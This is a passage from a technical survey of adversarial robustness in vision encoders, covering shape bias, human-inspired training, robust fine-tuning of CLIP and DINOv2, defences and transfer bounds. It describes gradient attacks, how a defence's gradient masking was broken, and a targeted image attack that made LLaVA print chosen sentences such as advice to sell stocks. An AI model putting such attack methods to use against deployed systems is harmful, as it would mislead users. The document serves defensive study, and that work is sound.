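People recognise a dog in a cartoon, in fog or half hidden behind a fence, and the pixel changes that defeat an encoder make little difference to them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) note in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that attacks often transfer between networks but do not transfer comparably to people. Bounded networks limit how far any change can move the output. The researchers in this section instead want to change which parts of the visual information a network uses, hoping that a model which processes images more as people do will also cope with changes that were absent from its training.

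Human robustness also develops early. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children and 9 adults on distorted pictures and found that robustness was essentially in place by the age of five. This is evidence against the idea that human robustness comes from a lifetime of examples, although five years still provides a lot of visual data.

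### Shape bias and texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures with conflicting shape and texture by using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% when shown a cat with elephant skin, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

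Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of all those that follow either shape or texture:

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

A network with a shape-bias score below 0.5 has a texture bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of about 0.96 for adults, 0.90 for four-year-olds and between 0.2 and 0.4 for most networks.

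The score excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that followed shape on 18 pictures out of 100, followed texture on 2 and matched neither on the other 80 would still score 0.9.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture is a poor guide to the class. The network learned to rely on shape, but it was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training on both datasets together and then fine-tuning on ImageNet made the network slightly more accurate than the standard one. They also reported that a stronger shape bias improved robustness, which made shape bias a popular target for people trying to build robust models.

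### The developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. Lu and colleagues suspected that this helps them learn, because a baby who cannot see fine texture has to rely on outlines. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and used the curves to degrade a network's training images according to an "age" that increases with each epoch. At two months per epoch, the network reaches age 25 after 150 epochs.

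The method, called the developmental visual diet (DVD), changes three things.

1. **Acuity.** The program blurs the image with a Gaussian filter, whose width depends on the acuity at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision.
2. **Colour.** It mixes the colour image with a grey copy, $I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$, where the colour sensitivity $S_t$ rises from 0 to 1 with age t.
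3. **Contrast.** It splits the image into waves of different widths with a Fourier transform and deletes the weak ones.

A wave disappears if its power is below the threshold

$$T_t = \frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is in months. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. With β = 0.0001, a network at "birth" loses roughly every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

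Lu and colleagues mostly trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch, on up to 1.5 million images. On ecoset, a dataset with 565 everyday categories, the ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 and 63.0% accuracy. A mild version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A balanced version, DVD-B, reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest version reached 0.90, within the human range. The diet also raised shape bias in vision transformers and self-supervised networks.

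Contrast mattered most in DVD-B, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. The contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry an object's overall structure and weak ones carry mostly texture, so deleting the weak ones leaves the shape. The order of the ages also mattered, because shuffling them at random lowered the shape bias even though the network saw the same mixture of degraded images.

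IllusionBench hides abstract shapes in the layout of natural scenes. A network trained on the strongest version of the diet identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 16% for two CLIP models. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. So a network can do well on the cat-and-elephant test without being good at recognising shapes in general.

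None of these networks is a foundation model. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to foundation-model pretraining. It applies a similar diet at the start of self-supervised training on video, then switches to standard training. The resulting models were better at object recognition and depth perception than models given standard training from start to finish, on both familiar and new kinds of data. The 2025 version of the paper also reports that the diet makes models more robust to corruptions.

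### How the diet does under corruptions and attacks

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image degradation. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation and missing pixels. The blur results are the least surprising, since DVD-B's training included blurred images. The gains on snow and noise are better evidence for the original argument, because its training included neither.

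DVD-B withstood attacks better than the ordinary network, but the tests used only very small perturbations. Accuracy rose from 11% for the ordinary network to 39% for DVD-B under PGD, and from 17% to 40% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. The largest budget in these tests was 0.001 of the brightness range, or about 0.26/255, which is roughly a sixteenth of the usual 4/255 and a quarter of one brightness level. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of the changes away.

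DVD-B is therefore less fragile than an ordinary network, but these tests do not show that it is robust in the sense used for AdvXL or ΔCLIP. Its accuracy already drops to 39% at 0.26/255, so it would probably be very low at 4/255.

Lu and colleagues also compared the diet with adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as long. The adversarially trained networks did well against white-box attacks, but DVD-B did better on most natural degradations, though not on JPEG compression. DVD-B was also about twice as accurate under heavy impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Lu and colleagues count this noise as a black-box attack, but it belongs with the corruptions because it is random.

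The same comparison is evidence against shape bias as an explanation of robustness to attacks. The adversarially trained network resisted white-box attacks even though its shape bias was lower than that of the DVD networks and well below the human range. Shape bias may help with snow and noise, but a network evidently does not need much of it to resist attacks.

### AligNet

Another way to make a network more human-like is to train it on people's judgements or on recordings from brains. *Monkey upload*, for example, aligns a network's representations with those in the visual cortex of macaques. It cites earlier studies that used V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and reported better robustness to attacks and corruptions. But it also points out that V1 is sensitive to slight changes in the image because it responds to simple edges and bars.

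The largest project based on human judgements is AligNet, from Google DeepMind. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., 2025) argues that encoders are good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. An ordinary classifier can represent lizards as similar to plants and fruit because their colours, textures and backgrounds are similar.

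AligNet starts with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transformation of a SigLIP encoder's embeddings that raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by how often people agree with one another.

This adjusted encoder then served as a teacher. It judged 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, which provided far more training data than the original answers covered. For each set, the similarities between the three possible pairs become probabilities:

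$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{e^{z_1 \cdot z_2/\tau} + e^{z_1 \cdot z_3/\tau} + e^{z_2 \cdot z_3/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture i and τ is a temperature. The student encoder learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2$$

The second term keeps the student's weights θ close to their pretrained values θ*, so that the student retains what it learned in pretraining.

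AligNet is a method for fine-tuning pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, so it does not change pretraining itself. A developer could still release the adjusted encoder as the standard version, and later users would then get any added robustness without extra work.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the encoders with linear probes. Every model became more accurate on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and on the four BREEDS datasets, where the training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same class, such as different breeds of dog. The ImageNet-A gain is useful for a relatively light procedure, though choosing a larger encoder can add more.

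Some of the gain may come from copying a strong teacher rather than from the human judgements. The 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues includes a control that trained the student on the unadjusted SigLIP teacher. For a base-size ImageNet classifier, agreement with people rose from 34.9% to 47.5% in this control and to 60.5% with full AligNet. For DINOv2, the control slightly lowered agreement, while AligNet raised it from 51.2% to 62.1%. The human judgements clearly matter for agreement with people, but these figures don't measure their effect on robustness.

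Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the method improves robustness, which is true for distribution shift. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, though it is sometimes called adversarial. Better accuracy on it is not evidence that an encoder can withstand PGD attacks.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that a model can agree with people on nearly all images and still be easy to attack deliberately, because an attacker searches for the few on which the model and people disagree. Their defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, uses ideas from human vision. Human eyes constantly make tiny movements, and resolution falls towards the edge of the visual field, so the brain never has to rely on one sharp, still frame.

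The defence makes four copies of each image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise to the copies, and randomly shifts each one's position, contrast and colour slightly. It scales the copies back to the same size and feeds them to the network together, as 12 colour channels instead of 3.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still represent a dog. They train a small classifier on each layer and combine the answers with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. An attack that makes only one layer extremely confident in "car" therefore has little effect on the combined answer.

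They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 in this way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, their best combination of three such models had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained models on RobustBench had 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points, but even a result at the low end would have been remarkable.

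### The re-evaluation and Fort's reply

The defense's apparent robustness did not hold up under further testing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking, meaning that the gradients are a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples. The random changes to the input make the loss surface extremely spiky, and CrossMax hides directions that would be useful to an attacker.

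They trained the defence with its official code and strengthened the attack in four stages. First, they ran PGD for 500 steps. Second, they computed the attack on a copy of the model that averages the layers' answers instead of using CrossMax, then applied the result to the real model. Third, they averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input. Finally, they used more steps, more averaging and a different loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images at 8/255.

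| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaged over random inputs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Combining this attack with a second one lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The 72% model was not public, so the fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is between 62% and 11%.

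The first version of the re-evaluation reported almost no robustness because of a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version. Using a stronger model and a correctly bounded attack, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than 14% but less than half of the original 48%.

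Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. One attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, also picked "road". This is an objection to fixed budgets, but such attacks probably account for only a small part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable. If alterations of 8/255 often changed an image's true class, an adversarially trained model could hardly have kept 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

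So far, the gains from imitating human vision are well supported for corruptions and distribution shift, but not for strong attacks at standard budgets. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hoped that a model would be robust if its adversarial perturbations made sense to people. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust models often have this property, but a model can have it and still be easy to attack.

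## The case for adding robustness after pretraining

Most people who need a robust encoder cannot pretrain one. Even ΔCLIP's shortened training needed a large TPU pod, and each new generation of encoders would need another run of the same size. But anyone can download an excellent ordinary encoder for free, so it seems sensible to take the best one and make it robust afterwards.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding robustness after pretraining can take little compute. The team fine-tuned CLIP for two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack, which took about 28 million passes at 11 per image. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes, so the fine-tuning added about 0.2% to the number of passes.

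Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also favour adding robustness after pretraining. When they adversarially fine-tuned the whole network, ordinary pretraining did about as well as adversarial pretraining.

### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first widely used method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It treats CLIP's zero-shot classifier as an ordinary classifier and trains it adversarially. Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the frozen text encoder and $t_k$ a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for class k. The score of class k is $f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$, and TeCoA solves

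$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

where z is the attacked version of image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct class. The training images come from one labelled dataset, usually ImageNet, but some of the robustness carries over to other datasets. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

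Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA's loss involves only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so it does nothing to keep pictures of other things close to their own names. When they trained TeCoA at 4/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 75%, but the average on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 54.2%.

Because the loss uses cosine similarity, it also doesn't constrain the length of the embeddings, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink them arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can harm a system that uses the raw embeddings.

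### FARE, and why its encoder can replace CLIP's

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor text. The original encoder $\phi_0$ supplies the target, and the new encoder φ learns to produce the same embedding even when an attacker adds a change δ to the image:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2\right]$$

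The allowed choices of δ include 0, which leaves the image unaltered, so a small loss means the new encoder also gives clean images nearly the same embeddings as before.

This is why FARE's encoder can go straight into an existing system. LLaVA, for example, feeds CLIP's embeddings through a small connecting network into a language model. Its developers trained both parts to work with those embeddings, so a replacement encoder has to produce nearly the same ones.

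Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_0(x)\|$ when the image's embedding moves by a distance d. If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.1, no similarity changes by more than 0.02. An image with similarities of 0.30 to the right text and 0.25 to a wrong one would keep its label.

The FARE encoder was tested in LLaVA with an attack meant to make the model print six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 images for each. With 10,000 steps at 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials against the original LLaVA and in none after the FARE encoder replaced the original one. No other part of LLaVA was retrained.

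An attacker can spoil a caption more easily than force a model to output an exact sentence. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO photographs was 115.5 with CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Under an attack designed only to lower the score, it fell to 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3 respectively. FARE scored higher than TeCoA in both cases, but the attack still cut its score by more than half.

The next table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the large CLIP encoder. The budget in the first column is the one used in fine-tuning.

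| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's narrow lead in the last column comes from a single dataset, PCAM. The task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, which suggests that it gives nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at 4/255, but FARE still leads at 2/255, by 45.5% to 41.8%.

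### Does the old embedding limit FARE's robustness?

The constraint that makes FARE easy to swap in may also limit its robustness. Its targets come from CLIP's original encoder, which has no robustness, and they keep classes only as far apart as CLIP left them. In the CLIP example from the section on bounded networks, an embedding of length 1 could move by only about 0.065 towards the wrong text before the answer changed. TeCoA can reduce its loss by moving classes further apart, but FARE's loss penalises any such move. CLIP's embeddings may also reflect faint details that an attacker can erase within the budget, and no encoder can recover those details from the attacked image.

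The evidence for this limit is mixed. TeCoA is 11 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet, but it was trained with the labels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* provides a better test because it compared the two methods on 14 datasets that neither had trained on. FARE had the best clean accuracy of all the fine-tuned encoders, at 59.5%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 21.0%. TeCoA had 51.4% clean accuracy and 32.2% robust accuracy.

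This ranking conflicts with the table above, probably in part because the training differed. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used the small ViT-B/32 encoder and a two-step attack at 1/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ViT-L/14 and ten steps at 2/255 or 4/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses both a light setting, modelled on TeCoA, and a stronger one, modelled on FARE. Robust accuracies therefore often can't be compared across papers, even for the same method.

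The limit is also partly a choice. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on ViT-B/32, FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2%. They kept the lower rate because the higher one reduced average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%.

### AdvFLYP

Several later methods try to keep more of what CLIP learned. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which adds to TeCoA a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the original CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the class labels with detailed descriptions of the images.

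AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, continues CLIP's training on a million web image–text pairs instead of using a labelled dataset. This essentially applies ΔCLIP's objective to an already pretrained model. The training runs on a single A100 GPU.

A fuller version adds two penalties. The first penalizes distance between the attacked image's embedding and either the clean image's embedding or the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image. The second does the same for the predicted match between images and texts. The table shows average accuracy on the 14 datasets in per cent, with AutoAttack at three budgets.

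| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

The penalty on predictions by itself raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 34.9% to 37.4%, while the penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%.

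Both the web data and the contrastive loss seem to help. When the same team had a vision-language model write captions for ImageNet and fine-tuned CLIP with those captions, the result beat earlier methods but not AdvFLYP. But web data is not better for every dataset. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, basic AdvFLYP had 4.7% robust accuracy and TeCoA had 13.1%. ΔCLIP also failed on EuroSAT, so starting adversarial training late does not prevent this problem.

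These encoders all have little robustness at 4/255, which is unsurprising because they were trained at 1/255. The AdvFLYP results therefore cannot show how well late training works at the standard budget.

The same experiments show that weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. TGA-ZSR, which trains CLIP to keep its attention on the right parts of an attacked image, had the second-best robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, at 37.9%, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

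*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares these methods using the same fine-tuning data, CC3M, another set of captioned web images. FARE again kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA on most datasets, and AdvFLYP usually fell between them. The choice of training images therefore does not fully explain the trade-off.

### Epsilon-Scheduling

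TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP each produce an encoder that one group can release and others can use, so its robustness can count as built in even though these methods add it after pretraining. Robust fine-tuning instead leaves adversarial training to each user, and it can fail badly if the encoder is not already robust.

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned six ordinary encoders on five datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. With a fixed attack budget of 4/255, some of the models were barely more accurate than guessing, even on clean images. In ordinary fine-tuning, models start to learn a new task in the first epoch. Under attack at 4/255, they started only around epoch 10 of 50 on the everyday objects of Caltech256, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The correlation between longer delays and lower final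 accuracy was above 90%.

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the model learn the task first and then raises the budget gradually. If the target budget is $\varepsilon_g$, the training budget at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_g \cdot \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\right)\right)$$

They set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero for the first 12 epochs, about 2/255 at epoch 24, and 4/255 from epoch 37 on. The gradual rise matters because jumping straight from zero to the full budget usually destroyed what the model had learned.

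Some of the results at 4/255 are below, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder and task | Fixed budget | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP vision transformer, cars | 4.9 / 3.0 | 86.7 / 58.6 |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 49.2 / 19.4 | 70.1 / 19.6 |
| Swin, everyday objects | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| Vision transformer, dogs | 56.4 / 20.0 | 70.7 / 15.7 |

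The schedule makes training work in the runs that had failed, but where a fixed budget already worked, it mostly improves clean accuracy. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations. At 8/255, where fixed-budget training nearly always failed, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 28 of 30. Most of these scores come from a ten-step attack, so they might be lower under AutoAttack.

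Ngnawé and colleagues also average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, a measure they call expected robustness:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

The schedule improved this average in all 30 combinations at both budgets. The average weights clean accuracy heavily, which is reasonable if attacks vary in strength but less so if every attacker uses the full budget.

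### Robustness Tokens and ZePAD

Some methods leave the pretrained weights alone or add further networks beside them. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, keep DINOv2 frozen and add ten learned vectors, or tokens, to the patch vectors that enter the transformer. If f is the encoder, r the new tokens and $x^{\text{adv}}$ an attacked image, they choose r to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(f([r, x]), f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x^{\text{adv}}]), f(x)\big)\right]$$

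The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were, and the second moves the embeddings of attacked images back to the same place, much as FARE does. Training used 1,600 ImageNet images and converged in under 200 steps.

For the base-size DINOv2 with a linear output layer, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 50.0%. On the segmentation dataset ADE20K, the score under attack rose from 3.1 to 23.4, about half the clean score of 45.1. The largest model reached 69.9% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images.

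The attacker computes these attacks on the original DINOv2, without the tokens, so by the definitions in the first section they are transfer attacks from a public model, although Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box. The budget is also tighter than its nominal 8/255, because a separate limit on image quality holds the root-mean-square change to about 2.6/255.

The defence therefore depends on keeping the tokens secret. A developer who publishes a DINOv2 that includes them also gives them to attackers. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens, since training is quick, and use them to build a stronger attack.

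*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) also assumes an attacker who works from a public encoder. Its system, ZePAD, combines three encoders. The defender adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders that had different self-supervised pretraining, and trains the third on clean local data. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system relies on each classifier's confidence. The third encoder's classifier tends to be more confident on ordinary images, and the other two on attacked ones.

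Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with 11 self-supervised methods and six datasets, and report gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.86%. Clean accuracy did not drop. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy over the 11 methods rose from 93.3% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.4% to 94.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The jump on SVHN probably comes more from the third encoder, which was trained on house numbers, than from any improvement in the public ones. ZePAD also has to run three encoders on every image. An attacker who obtained all three could try to fool the adversarially tuned pair while raising their confidence, which is a harder test than attacking the public encoder alone.

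### Defences at the time of use

The lightest option is to alter the image just before the encoder receives it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. With three levels, a small DINOv2 model classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, down from 94.9% without the defence. Under the strongest of three attacks at 3/255, it scored 79.6%, compared with 0.4% without a defence and 69.7% with blurring alone.

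In those tests, the attacker has the encoder and the output layer but does not account for the dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tried an informed attacker, who approximates the gradient by treating the rounding step as if it changed nothing, and report that the defence held up. There are other ways to attack a defence that includes a step with no useful gradient. Ensemble Everything Everywhere also looked strong until other researchers found better approximations of the gradient.

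One objection to adding robustness after pretraining is that adversarial training is incompatible with frozen encoders, because changing the encoder would mean retraining everything attached to it. FARE is a counterexample, at least for LLaVA. Its encoder replaced LLaVA's original one without retraining the rest of the model, though caption quality dropped somewhat.

Test-time counterattacks use CLIP's encoder to undo an attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) found that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little. The defence adds noise n and measures $\tau = \|f(x+n) - f(x)\| / \|f(x)\|$. If τ is below 0.2, it treats the image as suspicious and uses PGD to push the embedding away from where it started. The paper considers an attacker who knows CLIP's weights and tries to raise its classification loss. An attacker who also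 knew about the check could try to produce images with a normal τ. Xing and colleagues note that attacks designed for a particular defence have beaten earlier test-time methods.

Dithering and counterattacks both act outside the encoder, so neither counts as built-in robustness.

### Matching adversarial pretraining

Adding robustness after pretraining is sufficient only if it matches adversarial pretraining with the same model size, data and attack. ΔCLIP's large lead over TeCoA and FARE does not settle whether it can, because ΔCLIP used a different model size and different data, and part of its training used a larger attack budget.

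Ngnawé and colleagues report results for ordinary and robust pretraining with the same architectures. On aircraft at 4/255, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining and Epsilon-Scheduling reached 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy, while one with robust pretraining and a fixed budget reached 78.3% and 62.0%. On everyday objects, the robustly pretrained encoder led by only about six points in robust accuracy and had lower clean accuracy. These results favour robust pretraining, especially on aircraft, the harder task, although the two encoders may not have been pretrained on the same data.

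AdvFLYP comes closest to applying ΔCLIP's approach after pretraining, but nobody appears to have run it with a large encoder, a billion web pairs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The amount of data needed for such a run would matter as much as the final score. If a few million attacked images were enough, a university laboratory could make each new encoder robust soon after its release. If it took billions, adding robustness after pretraining would cost about as much as adversarial pretraining, and most users would still depend on the few companies that can afford it.

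## What theory says about robustness passing to new tasks

People will use an encoder on tasks that its developer never tested, whether it becomes robust during pretraining or afterwards. Experiments can cover only a few of these tasks, so several groups have tried to prove when robustness carries over. Their proofs cover much simpler models than CLIP or DINOv3, but they identify some of the conditions that matter.

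### A bound based on how far the embedding moves

The most general result covers a frozen encoder with a linear output layer. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Laura Nern and colleagues bound the loss that an attacker can add on any new task. Write g for the encoder and W for the output layer's weights, with one row $W_j$ per class, so that the class scores are $Wg(x)$. The theorem assumes that

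- the model is fixed, and the n test images are independent draws from the new task's distribution;
- the loss always lies between 0 and some ceiling $C_2$;
- the loss changes by at most $C_1$ times the largest change in any class score.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1 \max_j \|W_j\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

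The left side is the expected loss under attack minus the expected loss on clean images. The average on the right is the embedding shift, which is how far an attacker can move a typical image's embedding. The theorem also has versions for losses whose sensitivity is measured by the ℓ1 or ℓ2 change in the scores, and these use a different measure of the size of W.

The proof uses the fact that each score is a dot product. If the embedding moves by a distance s, the score of class j therefore changes by at most $\|W_j\|_2 \, s$. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, so $C_1 = 2$. Multiplying these factors and averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term allows for the error from testing only n images.

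Suppose the longest row of W has length 1.5 and attacks move the embeddings by 0.2 on average. The first term is then 2 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With 10,000 images, a loss ceiling of 10 and 95% confidence, the second term adds 0.14. If the loss on clean images is 0.4, the loss under attack is at most about 1.14.

A second theorem covers single images. Its condition is the same as for bounded networks, except that the image's embedding shift replaces the Lipschitz constant times the budget. The guarantee is weaker in practice because PGD may miss the largest shift.

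Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two adversarially pretrained encoders. They attacked the CIFAR-100 encoder at 8/255 and the ImageNet encoder at only 1/255, and trained the output layers on clean images. The bounds in the table are the first term of the formula, computed from their figures.

| Pretraining | New task | Embedding shift | Loss added by attack | Bound | Clean / robust accuracy (%) |
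|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 70.9 / 42.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 | 84.0 / 56.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 78.5 / 56.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 | 92.0 / 16.0 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 | 213 | 87.0 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 |

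Every bound held, but the bounds were 12 to 55 times higher than the loss the attacks actually added. The condition for single images was also strict. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images survived the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition, and all of those survived.

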